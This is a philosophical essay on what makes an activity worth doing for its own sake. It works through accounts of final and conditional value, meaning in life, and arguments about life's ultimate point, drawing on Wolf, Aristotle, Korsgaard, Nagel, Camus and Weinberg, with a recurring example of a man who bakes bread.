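# What Makes an Activity Worth Doing for Its Own Sake

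## What the question asks

People do some things for what they get out of them and other things for their own sake. Philosophers of value try to explain what makes an activity worth doing apart from anything it leads to, and whether a life spent on such activities gains meaning from them. Take a man who bakes bread every Saturday, although the supermarket sells a decent loaf for less than his ingredients and time are worth. If a friend asks why he bakes, he can say that he wants bread to eat, because it keeps him alive and gives him some pleasure. But the supermarket loaf would do that too, so he has explained why he wants bread but not why he bakes it. He might add that the smell cheers up the house, or that kneading calms him down after a week at the office, but he could get those things in other ways. Eventually he runs out of further purposes and says that he likes making bread and wants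 to make it well.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that answers like that of a baker who says he bakes because he likes it are more respectable than most theories of motivation allow. Philosophers have tended to sort reasons for action into self-interest and duty. Wolf describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume with wings that stand out at a good angle. She does not believe that the lost sleep is good for her, and no duty requires the wings. She does it out of love for her daughter. Cellists who practise and gardeners who weed for longer than is good for them have a similar motive, because they care about the music or the garden. Wolf calls both kinds of reason "reasons of love". A baker who throws out a batch because the crumb is too dense has such a reason. It may still be a bad one, since people can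 love things that do not merit it, as when a teenager signs over his trust fund to a cult. So the baker's remark that he likes baking does not yet show that baking is worth the trouble.

### Meaning in life

Wolf connects these reasons with meaning in life, a value that a life, or part of one, can have to a greater or lesser degree. People want meaning as an end and not only for its effects. Philosophers call this kind of value final value, as opposed to the instrumental value of a means. Ecclesiastes already describes everything as futile, but the first English writer to use the words "the meaning of life" was Thomas Carlyle, in 1834, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*. English-speaking analytic philosophers made the subject a field of its own only in the 1980s.

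Happiness and meaning are different values. Hammerton's *The Good Life Paradox* sets out a common argument for this, using two people who spend their lives on the sofa with junk food and old sitcoms. One enjoys it rather more and so has the better time, yet neither life seems more meaningful than the other. An activity can also be meaningful without bringing much happiness. Writing a book, training for a triathlon or nursing a sick friend can bring a good deal of stress and pain, as Wolf notes, but people take these things on anyway and would not call the time empty.

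Meaning also differs from moral rightness. A clerk who keeps his promises, pays his debts and treats everyone fairly, but is bored by nearly everything he does, could still complain that his life lacks meaning. Wolf's own cases are the conscripted soldier and the assembly-line worker, who may know that their work is valuable and still feel no connection with it. A person can also add meaning to a life in ways that have little to do with virtue. Thaddeus Metz gives the examples of making a scientific discovery and becoming an excellent dancer in the main survey of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026).

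Another, larger question is whether the human species, or the universe, exists for some purpose. A nurse who believes that life on Earth began by accident and will one day disappear without trace can still sensibly ask whether her thirty years on the ward have meant anything. And even if God made humanity for a purpose, one particular man could fail to do his part in it. Philosophers use "the meaning *of* life" for the question about the whole and "meaning *in* life" for the question about a person. Nearly all the recent analytic work concerns the person, and so does the baker's question.

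### What most philosophers accept, and who does not

Metz finds that most analytic philosophers agree that meaning is good for its own sake and that it comes in degrees, so one decade of a life, or one whole life, can have more of it than another. A person whose life has little meaning still has the same claim to respect and help as anyone else. Philosophers also mostly agree on the best examples, which can be summarised as "the good, the true, and the beautiful". The good covers love, friendship and morality. The true covers inquiry, such as education and discovery. The beautiful covers creative work, mainly the arts, though Metz allows that humour, fashion and gardening may count. Philosophers mention Gandhi, Einstein, Mandela, Cézanne and Picasso as examples of people whose lives had meaning.

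The opposite extreme is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a huge stone up a hill for ever, only to see it roll back down each time. His task is boring, hard and futile, which makes him the standard test case for theories of meaning.

A minority thinks that "meaning" is another name for well-being, or for part of it. Well-being here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which need not be a matter of pleasure alone. This view has some basis, since, as Hammerton observes, theorists of well-being and theorists of meaning divide into the same camps and list the same goods, among them love, knowledge and achievement. The sofa example separates meaning only from pleasure, so meaning may still coincide with the rest of well-being. Hammerton argues that the two have the same ingredients but that people add them up differently. On his account, balance matters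 for well-being, so a varied life with 98 units of good may go better for its owner than a lopsided one with 100, whereas only the total matters for meaning. Charles Darwin's concentration on science may therefore have made his life more meaningful but worse for him, as he came to feel when he regretted giving up poetry. The two values then differ only slightly, since everything that counts towards meaning is also an ingredient of well-being. Who is right matters little for the baker, because if meaning is part of well-being, he can still ask whether baking makes his life go better in that respect, and the same puzzles arise.

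Other dissenters read meaning as intelligibility. In *Meaningfulness as Sensefulness*, Thomas (2019) observes that someone who finds a stranger in his office chair and demands "What is the meaning of this?" wants an explanation. Thomas thinks that people who ask about the meaning of life want one too, and he notes that Spanish, French, German and Italian speakers all use their word for "sense" in the phrase. On his account, a life's meaningfulness is the richness of certain of its features, such as its origin, purpose and impact, multiplied by how intelligible they are.

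Landau (2021), in *Is Meaning in Life Constituted by Value or Intelligibility?*, replies that most of the usual examples do not settle whether meaning consists in value or intelligibility. People who lose a job or a spouse often say that life has lost its meaning, but they have lost something valuable and are also bewildered, so their cases fit both views. Landau therefore looks for cases that have one without the other. Adrian is a clever, idle heir who despises himself and everyone else and amuses himself by stealing private pictures from strangers' phones and posting them online. Even if psychologists and sociologists could explain every detail of his life, it would have little meaning. In another example, which Landau borrows from Metz, a passer-by rushes into a burning house and saves a child. She cannot say afterwards why she did it, and Landau supposes that nobody else can explain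 it either. Most people would still call the rescue meaningful.

Thomas can partly answer the first case, because a life that is clear but thin also scores low on his measure, and Adrian's life is fairly thin. The rescuer is a harder case for him. If intelligibility multiplies everything else, an act that no one can explain should have almost no meaning, and that seems wrong. Landau reports finding no case in which meaning and value diverged in this way, though this depends heavily on which lives one is willing to call meaningful.

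Christopher Woodard, in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, accepts that meaning is real and distinct but doubts that it is good for its own sake. One reason is that suffering and injustice can always get worse, whereas in ordinary speech nothing has less meaning than a meaningless thing, so meaning stops at zero. Some philosophers answer that meaning can go below zero, as Metz thinks it does when someone blows up the Sphinx for fun. Woodard replies that moral or aesthetic badness already explains what is wrong with that. He then imagines two torturers who commit exactly the same acts. Eugene simply follows orders. Frederick can bring himself to do it only because it is part of his long study of the methods of the Spanish Inquisition, which takes planning and skill and keeps him up reading at night. Woodard thinks Frederick's torturing is more meaningful but cannot see that this makes it, or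 his life, any better. He concludes that meaning may be valuable only for its effects, such as motivating people.

This works only if we grant that Frederick's project has meaning. Wolf would not, since she requires that the object of a person's devotion be worthy of it. Woodard anticipates this objection and argues that if meaning can exist only in activities that are good in some other way, it becomes hard to tell apart from virtue or well-being. But he offers all this as a difficulty for the majority, and he admits that his appeal to intuition may not carry much weight with them. The view that meaning is good for its own sake is still the natural place to start.

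### The main positions, and the effortless end

The deepest disagreement is over where meaning comes from. Subjectivists hold that an activity is meaningful because the person wants it, chooses it or cares about it. Objectivists hold that meaning depends at least partly on worth that does not come from anyone's attitudes. Many objectivists, including Wolf, hold the hybrid view that meaning needs both a worthwhile activity and a person who cares about it. A subjectivist would ask only whether the baker really cares about his bread, while an objectivist would also ask whether good bread, or the skill of making it, is worth caring about. Nihilists think that no human life can have meaning.

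Religious philosophers give another kind of answer, which Metz calls supernaturalism. In its strong form, a life has meaning only if God or an immortal soul exists, usually because meaning consists in carrying out God's purpose. Most of its defenders now prefer a moderate form, in which God or a soul would make a much greater meaning possible, partly because the lives of people like Einstein and Mandela seem meaningful even if there is no God. A moderate supernaturalist can therefore agree that some meaning comes from the activity itself, which is the part the baker is puzzled about.

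Suppose that a loaf better than any he can make arrives at his door every Saturday, free of charge. If he baked for the sake of the bread, he now has no reason to bake. If he baked for the sake of baking, it would be strange for him to lose heart on learning that his loaves went into the bin, yet he probably would. He seems to need the bread to matter, but he does not want to have it without making it. A rescue is different, because nobody would think that something worthwhile had been lost if the child in the burning house had walked out unharmed before the rescuer came by. But someone who copies the answers to a crossword from the back of the book has a full grid and has missed everything she wanted from it. These cases raise the question of whether work is worth doing when a person can have the result without it, and if so, what makes it worth doing. Philosophers have begun to ask this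 question about automated labour and about a hypothetical superintelligence, which could provide nearly everything that people now work to produce.

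## Means, ends and value for its own sake

The baker ran out of further purposes after three or four answers, and Aristotle thought that everyone must run out somewhere. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that some pursuits serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves generalship. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the process would go on to infinity, and our desire would be "empty and vain". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

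1. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, every end would have a further end behind it, without limit.
2. If every end had a further end behind it without limit, desire would be empty and vain.
3. Desire is not empty and vain.
4. So people do not choose everything for the sake of something else, and at least one end has nothing further behind it.

Premise 2 is not obvious, because someone could get every item in an endless series, one after another, and so satisfy each desire in turn. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, grants that the premise looks false as it stands but finds it plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. That seems right, because human lives are short, and a person who wanted each thing only for what came next would die without reaching anything she wanted for itself.

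Premise 1 has a gap. A man might work to earn money, earn money to buy food, and eat to have the strength to work. Each of his three ends serves another, so none comes last. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, points out that such circles defeat the inference, and that commentators as early as Aquinas seem to have missed this. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe answer that the man could get everything he desires and still get nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that he might also want one of the three for its own sake, perhaps because he enjoys his food. His desires would then not be empty, even though each of his ends still serves another. This leaves a weaker conclusion than Aristotle's, that unless desire is empty, people want at least one thing for its own sake, whether or not they also want it for something else.

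Even if the regress argument had no gap, it would not show that there is only one final end. J. L. Ackrill, Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach all accused Aristotle of a fallacy, that of moving from the premise that every activity aims at some end people want for itself to the conclusion that all activities aim at the same one. That doesn't follow, just as every road can lead somewhere without all roads leading to the same town. Vranas, following Michael Wedin, thinks the charge is unfair, because he reads Aristotle as having a separate premise that there is some end which all the others serve. If that end is happiness, then every other end serves something further, so only happiness could be an end that serves nothing further. This reasoning is valid, but the regress argument gives no support for the added premise. Someone who doubts that everything we do serves one end can accept the regress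 argument and still believe that there are many final ends.

A final end can also be useful. Aristotle says that we would choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue even if nothing resulted from them, but that we also choose them for the sake of happiness. In an example that Vranas takes from C. D. C. Reeve, a cellist can play both for the sake of playing and for the sake of the quartet.

### Two distinctions

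Philosophers long contrasted instrumental value with "intrinsic value", a phrase they used both for the value a thing has as an end and for the value it has in itself. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012; first published in 1983) separates these two senses. It distinguishes ends from means. It also distinguishes things that have value in themselves, because of their internal properties, from things that get their value from elsewhere, such as their history or their part in people's lives. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities.

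| | Final: people value it as an end | Instrumental: people value it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic: it has its value in itself** | A person, to someone who loves her | The same person, to a schemer who uses her |
| **Extrinsic: its value depends on something else** | An enamelled frying pan, to its proud owner | Money, to a shopper |

The columns describe how people value things and the rows describe how things have value, and people can be wrong about the value things have. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of a miser, who values money for its own sake although it is good only for what it buys. Things can also be useful without anyone valuing them, as penicillin was for thousands of years. Langton therefore treats instrumental value as something that things have, and as a kind of extrinsic value because it depends on a thing's effects. On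 that reading the top right cell is empty, because nothing can be useful purely in itself. She also notes that a man who treasures his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage fits neither column, because he values it neither for itself nor for its effects.

The dispute is over the bottom left cell. Traditional value theory, which follows the British philosopher G. E. Moore, leaves it empty because it holds that whatever is good for its own sake is good because of what it is like in itself. If that is right, it is hard to see how the baker's work could be good for its own sake, since its worth seems to depend on whether anyone eats the bread, which is not part of baking.

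This dispute differs from the one between subjectivists and objectivists, although Korsgaard's essay tends to treat them as one. She counts an end as extrinsically good when its goodness comes from someone's interest in it. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) answer with a comparison from chess. Whether a move is legal depends only on the move and the position on the board, even though no move would be legal without human conventions. Similarly, baking might have value only because people care about it, while everything they care about is in the baking itself.

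### The pan, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard's examples are luxurious tools, such as a mink coat and a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. People who long for a mink coat would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they don't want it only for warmth. Yet nobody would have thought of coats if humans did not feel the cold. Similarly, the pan's owner may value it far beyond its use in cooking, but if it could not fry anything it would be just an odd piece of painted metal. Its usefulness is a condition of its value as an end, but not enough to give it that value, since most frying pans are useful and nobody treasures them.

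The American philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. He tentatively suggests that, although the pen served its purpose long ago, its existence still makes the world richer because of what it was used to do. An identical pen from the same box would not add this value.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One objection is that admirers value the dress as a means of connecting with her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how admirers came to value the dress, even if admirers value it for its own sake. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which we might value even if we could never go there.

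One of the two main replies follows W. D. Ross, who held that only facts, never objects, are good for their own sake. On this view, a pan that matters to its owner has no final value. If anything here does, it is the fact that the pan plays a certain part in the owner's life. That fact includes the pan's relation to its owner, so the fact's value is intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that a wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also point out that people respond to valuable objects by cherishing and protecting them, not only by preferring that certain facts hold.

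The other reply is that the examples count against the view they are meant to support. Final value is where explanation stops, so a thing that is good for its own sake should not owe that goodness to the goodness of something else. But Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the pen would have final value because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good. Its value is therefore derivative. The dress's value is derivative too, since it would not be the same if Diana had been a villain. In his dissertation, *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (2017), Tucker concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value. They can stir the feelings of particular people, and so they are valuable to those people.

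I find this convincing about the dress and fairly convincing about the pen, but less so about the pan. The word "because" covers two relations here. A match lights because someone strikes it and because there is oxygen in the room, but the oxygen only allows the striking to work. The pan's usefulness may be like the oxygen. Its colour and workmanship make the pan worth treasuring, but they don't count for much unless the pan is useful. Tucker considers a looser definition, on which a value is derivative only if it comes entirely from the value of something else. He objects that almost everything would then count as final, since even a knife's usefulness depends partly on its shape. But the knife's usefulness still gets all its value from what the cutting is for, while the pan's beauty doesn't get its value from the eggs cooked in it.

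Tucker's alternative also assumes that final value is impersonal, a value "from the perspective of the universe", so that being precious to somebody is a different and lesser thing. This assumption is disputable, since Korsgaard (2025) argues in *The Natural History of the Good* that everything good must be good for someone.

### Cooking, carpentry and medicine

Whether or not the idea of conditional final value applies to pans, it fits activities well. A woman spends an afternoon making a stew for six friends and takes more care over it than anyone will notice. If the friends cancel and the stew goes to waste, her afternoon is much less worthwhile, even though she did the same chopping and stirring. Yet she did not cook only for the sake of the meal, because she would have turned down an offer to have the same stew delivered.

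According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), when only the last item in a chain has value for its own sake, nothing of value is lost if someone finds a shorter route to it. So if something is lost when she has the stew delivered instead of cooking it, the stew was not the only thing with value of its own. She may have wanted some other result, such as her friends' gratitude. But if she would still rather cook when their gratitude was certain either way, she most likely values the cooking, on condition that somebody eats the stew.

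A carpenter may cut a neat dovetail joint at the back of a drawer where nobody will look. The neatness would have little value if the joint didn't hold. But screws would hold the drawer together just as well, so strength alone cannot explain why the carpenter takes the trouble.

The condition is stricter in medicine. A surgeon may love operating and see a worth in doing it well that goes beyond the patient's recovery. But operating on a healthy man would be a crime, however skilfully she did it, and if a pill would cure a patient as well, she ought to prescribe the pill. Aristotle names health as the end of medicine and says that where an activity has a separate product, the product is better than the activity. That seems truer of surgery than of cooking. A stew only has to be good to eat, which it still is if a restaurant could have sent one, but an operation has to be needed, and it isn't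 if a gentler treatment would work as well.

Tucker describes these cases without conditional value. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, he imagines a friendship that is good only if it makes the two friends happy, and argues that what is good as an end is then the happy friendship, a larger whole that includes the condition. Counting both the friendship and the happy friendship would count the same good twice. He would presumably say that cooking has no final value by itself, but that cooking a meal that people go on to eat does. The two descriptions hardly differ in practice. On either one, the cook loses something if the stew is thrown away or if a stranger's stew arrives instead.

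### Moore's isolation test

Moore tested whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the world, and asking whether its existence would be good. He used this test mainly against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. A hedonist has to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and Moore found that absurd.

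The test works best for something like a pleasant sensation, which we can at least try to picture alone. Activities are harder to isolate because they depend on their surroundings. Without the fire, nobody has been rescued, and without people to eat the food, the cook is heating vegetables for no reason. Applying the test to an activity therefore means either replacing it with a duller one that involves the same movements or letting the surroundings back in.

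Aristotle uses a milder version of the test, which removes only the results, when he says that we would choose honour and pleasure even if nothing came of them. The baker fails this version too, because he needs someone to eat his loaves, and a strict tester would conclude that he bakes only for the sake of bread. But he would not be content with the free loaf either. To pass either test, a thing must keep its value when its conditions are removed, and something with conditional final value, by definition, does not. Failing the tests therefore shows that baking is not unconditionally good, but not that it is only a means.

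Moore's principle of organic unities, that a whole can have more or less value than the sum of its parts, suggests a way to repair the test. He thought that the awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the awareness alone and the object alone have little or none. If we isolate a larger whole, such as a man baking well for people who enjoy the bread, it passes the test easily. But then the test no longer shows how much of the value comes from the baking and how much from the enjoyment, which is what the baker wanted to know.

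### Ends that change and ends that are useful

The American pragmatist John Dewey doubted that there are any fixed ends. He argued that the world keeps changing, that solving one problem brings on the next, and that an end in one setting is a means in another, so a timeless list of things to pursue for their own sake is a mistake. Many lives fit this description. A man may learn to bake for his daughter's birthday, then bake to run a stall at the village fair, and then keep the stall going because he likes the company. But the regress argument requires only that he want something for its own sake at each stage, and he does, even though his ends change.

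Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of art, went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. A rare stamp, for example, would lose its value if the Post Office printed a few hundred million more copies, although the stamp itself would not have changed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree about the stamp but see no reason why it could not have been valuable for its own sake while it was rare. Beardsley's more general argument is that even if something did have intrinsic value, we could not know it, so the idea can play no part in our reasoning. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that something can exist without our knowing it. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone decide what to do. A better answer is that we do seem to know some cases. A person with toothache can tell that the pain is bad without knowing what it will lead to.

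Aristotle compares a person who knows the chief good to an archer with a mark to aim at. Dewey reverses the comparison in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), arguing that people set up targets to make their shooting more effective and more meaningful, rather than shooting because there happen to be targets. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed a similar idea in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). He argues that means also give value to ends, whereas on the usual picture value passes only from ends to means. People need worthwhile things to do, and without them they sink into boredom, which Frankfurt regards as a serious threat to a person's mental life and not just an unpleasant feeling. Keeping busy is not enough, because an activity has to be for something, and it can be for something only if there is an end that the person wants for itself. So people need final ends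 partly because, without them, they would have nothing worthwhile to do.

A person choosing her goals should therefore consider both how good it would be to reach them and what she would be doing in the meantime. A modest goal that calls for years of varied and absorbing work may be better than a grander one that calls for very little work or a great deal of drudgery. Frankfurt's account also relies on conditional final value, since he thinks useful work is worth doing for its own sake because it is useful.

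Frankfurt's argument looks circular, since the activity is worthwhile because it serves the end, and the end is worth having because it makes the activity possible. If neither had any other source of value, neither would have any value to pass on. But a circle does no harm if at least one thing in it has value from elsewhere, as in Vranas's example, where the man also enjoys his food for its own sake. Frankfurt can say that the end already matters to the person, on his view because she cares about it, and that giving her something to do is an additional benefit.

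So the argument is not viciously circular, but it achieves less than it may seem to. It gives a person who cares about nothing a reason to wish that she cared about something. It cannot give her the goal, because a goal doesn't start to matter to her just because having one would be useful. The argument also shows what the baker stands to lose when the free loaf arrives. Bread is as good an end as it was before, but it no longer gives him anything to do, and wanting it more would not help because he already has it.

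## The argument that nothing has an ultimate point

A sceptic can accept Aristotle's point that people must stop somewhere when they give reasons, and still ask what entitles them to stop where they do. In *A Confession*, Leo Tolstoy describes a time when he could not stop asking for reasons. He wrote the book in 1879–80, at about fifty-one, when he had a family, a large estate and the fame that *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina* had brought him. Before he could attend to his land, his son's education or his next book, he felt that he had to know why he was doing it. He asked what it would matter if he came to own sixteen thousand acres and three hundred horses, or became more famous than Shakespeare or Molière. He was so afraid of killing himself that he hid a cord from himself and stopped going out shooting.

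Tolstoy compares himself to a traveller in an Eastern fable who jumps into a dry well to escape a wild beast and sees a dragon waiting at the bottom. The traveller clings to a twig while two mice gnaw through it, and he licks a few drops of honey from its leaves. The dragon is death, and the mice are day and night. The honey is Tolstoy's love for his family and for writing, which no longer tasted sweet to him. He wanted to know whether his life had any meaning that death would not destroy.

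His questions suggest an argument, which he does not set out in this form:

1. Whatever has a point gets it from something beyond itself that also has a point.
2. The activities in a life get their point, in the end, from the whole to which they belong.
3. Nothing lies beyond the whole that could give it a point.
4. So the whole has no point.
5. So none of the activities in it has a point either.

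The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject one of them. Tolstoy came to reject the third. He noticed that peasants with far harder lives than his went on working and died calmly, and he attributed this to their faith, which connected a finite life with an infinite God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this faith as a kind of irrational knowledge. People who share Tolstoy's demand but not his faith have to accept the conclusion, as he once did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few analytic philosophers now argue for nihilism this way, because most supernaturalists have moved to the moderate view.

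Tolstoy's crisis is good evidence that a person can have almost everything people want and still urgently question whether anything has an ultimate point. It is weaker evidence that nothing does, because despair can stop a person from enjoying things that are as good as ever.

### Nagel on the absurd

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel rejects the first two premises in his essay *The Absurd* (1971), observing that chains of justification "come repeatedly to an end within life". It is reasonable to take an aspirin for a headache, or to stop a child from putting his hand on a hot stove, without any larger purpose. A sceptic may insist that these reasons need further reasons behind them, but those would need others in turn, and no chain could ever be complete. The demand that something outside each reason must justify it is therefore faulty, because it would mean that nothing in any possible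 world could have a point.

Nagel also answers the thought that our lives are too short or too small to matter. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter then. If a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd, and if we are absurd at our present size, we would be no less absurd if we filled the universe. Tolstoy's complaint is still partly right, because some things do lose their value if they don't last. A sea wall that collapses in its first winter was a waste of effort. But even a sea wall has to last only as long as people live behind it.

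Nagel thinks a purpose beyond human life would not give our lives an ultimate point either. He imagines that other creatures have bred us for food. We would have a part in a larger plan, but we would not know whether those creatures' lives were worth anything, and it is hard to see how being eaten would make our lives meaningful to us. He allows that serving God is supposed to be different, but people could step back from God's purposes too and ask what made them worthwhile.

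Nagel still thinks that life is absurd. An ordinary situation is absurd when what someone is trying to do clashes badly with the facts, as when a man makes a long speech for a motion that has already passed. Nagel thinks life in general is absurd because two things that people cannot help doing clash. They take their lives seriously, choosing careers and worrying about their health and their friends, but they can also step back and watch themselves as they might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand. From there, everything they are serious about seems arbitrary or open to doubt, yet they go on taking it seriously. A mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse cannot step back in this way.

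This explains why the question keeps occurring to people with no obvious complaints, but it doesn't show that their reasons for acting are bad. Nagel compares the doubt to scepticism about whether there is a floor beneath us, and people who cannot refute that scepticism are still right to walk across the room.

### Defiance and irony

Albert Camus had also placed absurdity in a clash, but a different one. In *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), it lies between people's demand that the world make sense and the world's failure to do so. Camus rejects suicide, and he rejects religious faith as a way of dodging the problem. He recommends living with passion and using up everything life offers, in a spirit of revolt or scorn. His hero, Sisyphus, walks back down the hill to his stone, aware that the work will never end, and is superior to his fate because he scorns it. Camus ends by saying that "the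 struggle itself toward the heights is enough to fill a man's heart", and that we must imagine Sisyphus happy.

Nagel finds this defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. He argues that the clash is within us, so a better universe would not have removed it, and there is nobody to defy. If nothing matters, he adds, then that doesn't matter either, and we can live with irony instead of heroism or despair. An ironic baker would still weigh his flour to the gram and worry about the crust, while recognizing, perhaps with some amusement, that he could not justify the trouble to someone who doubted everything.

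Nagel's argument is the stronger one, but Camus's remark about struggle does not depend on defiance. A man could find that pushing a stone uphill filled his heart without feeling scorn for anyone. The American philosopher Richard Taylor later imagined a Sisyphus who wants to roll stones, to explore whether a full heart is enough to make the pushing worthwhile.

### Weinberg on the point of leading a life

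Rivka Weinberg, a philosopher at Scripps College, accepts that life as a whole has no point but denies that this makes the activities in it pointless. She gives the full argument in *Ultimate Meaning* (2021) and defends the same conclusion in her book *The Meaning of It All* (2026).

She defines a point as a valued end that gives a person a reason to make an effort. A builder hammers nails for the sake of shelter, and wants the shelter for the sake of whoever will live there. She argues that the end is always separate from the effort, even when a person seems to do something for its own sake. The point of a pleasant stroll is the joy and not the walking, and the point of stacking blocks with a child is the child, or the closeness between parent and child. Leading a life is also an effort, which includes making plans, trying to fit the past to the future and buying necessities such as dental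 floss. But a life includes all the ends that a person pursues in it, so no end is left outside it that could be the point of leading it.

In this argument, unlike the sceptic's, a valued end does not need a further point of its own. A lawyer who fights for civil rights does so for the sake of justice, and that is enough to give the work a point. Weinberg calls this Everyday Meaning. She argues that nobody can have Ultimate Meaning, which would be a point to leading a life at all. She imagines that the lawyer has achieved justice and asks, "then what?" The lawyer's life would go on with justice as part of it, so justice cannot be the point of leading that life. Heaven cannot be the point either, because an afterlife would be a further part of the same life.

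In *Don't Worry, Be Happy*, Turp, Hollinshead and Rowe (2022) attack both halves of the argument. They deny that joy is a separate product of walking. Following Alasdair MacIntyre, they point out that drinking Guinness and swimming at a particular beach give different pleasures, and are not two ways of getting the same pleasure. They also argue that many ends lie outside a person's life. For example, a campaigner who wants a fairer society for future generations wants something to happen to other people after her death.

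Weinberg (2022), in *Replies to Critics*, answers that the campaigner's pursuit of justice, and the value she places on it, still belong to the project of leading her life, however far the effects spread. But this reply holds a life to a stricter standard than anything else. Shelter belongs to the project of building a hut, since it is what the builder is after, and it can still be the point of building. Joy comes during a stroll, yet Weinberg treats it as separate enough from the walking to be its point. Love, knowledge and justice are at least as distinct from the effort of leading a life. So love should be able to be the point of a life even though it falls within that life, just as joy can be the point of a stroll.

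Her "then what?" test does not close this gap. After a good stroll, a man may wonder what to do next, but this doesn't show that the stroll had no point. Weinberg might say that a life is one project and needs an end that covers all of it. But a project can have several ends, or an end that people reach repeatedly, as a school does with each class it teaches. Saul Smilansky, reviewing the 2026 book, proposes such an end. He suggests that the point of living is to take part in things of value, and that doing so is valuable in itself.

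Weinberg considered a similar idea, that a life is a container for valuable things. She objected that a cup has a point only because someone outside the cup wants the coffee. But the person living a life benefits from what it contains, and doesn't have to stand outside it to do so.

### No end outside the whole

Even if Weinberg is right that nothing outside a life could be its end, it does not follow that the life is pointless in a sense that anyone should regret. People call an activity pointless when it needed a result and did not get one, as when a clerk fills in a form that nobody will read. That complaint does not apply to things with final value. A parent stacks blocks for the sake of the child and does not need to say what the child is for. The child has no end outside herself, but nobody concludes that she is pointless.

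To conclude that the whole has no point because it has no external end, the sceptic must also claim that it has no final value. Weinberg does say that life is a poor candidate for final value, because it is a biological state whose value people can reasonably question. This is plausible for merely being alive, but much less so for a whole human life, with its friendships and its work. Good parts do not guarantee a good whole, just as a dull novel can contain many fine sentences, but the sceptic needs the much stronger claim that no life is ever good as an end.

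Weinberg thinks that sadness is the fitting response to the lack of an ultimate point, even though such a point is impossible. She compares it to the sadness of a man of ninety-nine who can no longer run a marathon in under two and a half hours. The runner can say exactly what he misses, but it is harder to say what an external point would add. If a life served some end outside itself, it would be a means to that end. Weinberg objects that if a person lived as a footstool for a great artist, the purpose would belong to the artist. That seems right, but it makes an external point look less like a good we lack.

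Weinberg's case is stronger against Nagel's irony. Nagel's remark that it doesn't matter if nothing matters works only against people who believe that nothing matters, whereas Weinberg believes that many things matter, including the pointlessness of leading a life.

### The view from the universe

The South African philosopher David Benatar grants that a life can have meaning from the perspective of the person, of a society or of humanity, but argues that it has none from the perspective of the universe. He regards this as a serious lack. His reason is that what someone does on Earth over about seventy-five years makes almost no difference across billions of years and billions of light-years. Benatar's complaint is separate from Weinberg's, because whether a life has a point does not depend on whether it affects the cosmos.

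One reply is that importance depends on one's standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scraped knee, which is a major event for a four-year-old but trivial for the same person decades later. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that if humans were the only intelligent beings in the universe, we would matter enormously even on the cosmic scale, because nothing else would compete with us in importance.

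Weinberg objects that importance is only partly relative. Nobody could excuse a murder by pointing out that there are billions of other people, because each person matters whatever the total. In her view, this kind of importance does not shrink as we look from further away. But she adds that it gives us no extra meaning, because it is the same importance we had on Earth.

Her point about murder also counts against a more technical argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quentin Smith argued in 2003 that if space is infinite and every part of it has some value, then the universe already contains infinite value. Adding to an infinite total doesn't increase it, so on his view nothing we do makes a difference. One answer is that a person can gain meaning from being the source of something valuable even if the total stays the same. Also, if only the total mattered, killing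 someone would do no harm. It is much easier to believe that the total is the wrong thing to look at.

The phrase "the perspective of the universe" is misleading, because the universe has no concerns. An observer who could see all of space and time, however, might have some. If she cared about suffering, she would think a child's toothache was bad, even though it is a tiny part of what she sees. If she cared about nothing, she would be as indifferent to exploding galaxies as to the toothache, so we could not infer anything about small things in particular from her indifference. Benatar can still say that people would like to matter on the largest scale and cannot. Some philosophers reply that there is no reason to regret lacking this good, and Smilansky argues that lacking it has important advantages.

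### What happens to the baker

The baker's reasons for baking never depended on his life as a whole having a purpose, so he keeps them even if it has none. Doubts about whether anything has an ultimate point do threaten pursuits that depend on one. Someone who writes only to be remembered for ever has a reason to stop if he will not be, and someone who fasts only to reach heaven has a reason to stop if there is no heaven. A forester who plants oaks for timber needs the world to last only another century or so, which is a much safer assumption.

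A different kind of scepticism would apply to the baker. Some philosophers argue that there are no objective values, because such values would be unlike anything else in the universe. If they are right, an objectivist has to give up the worth of good bread along with the worth of everything else. But this argument does not depend on death, the size of the universe or the lack of an end beyond life.

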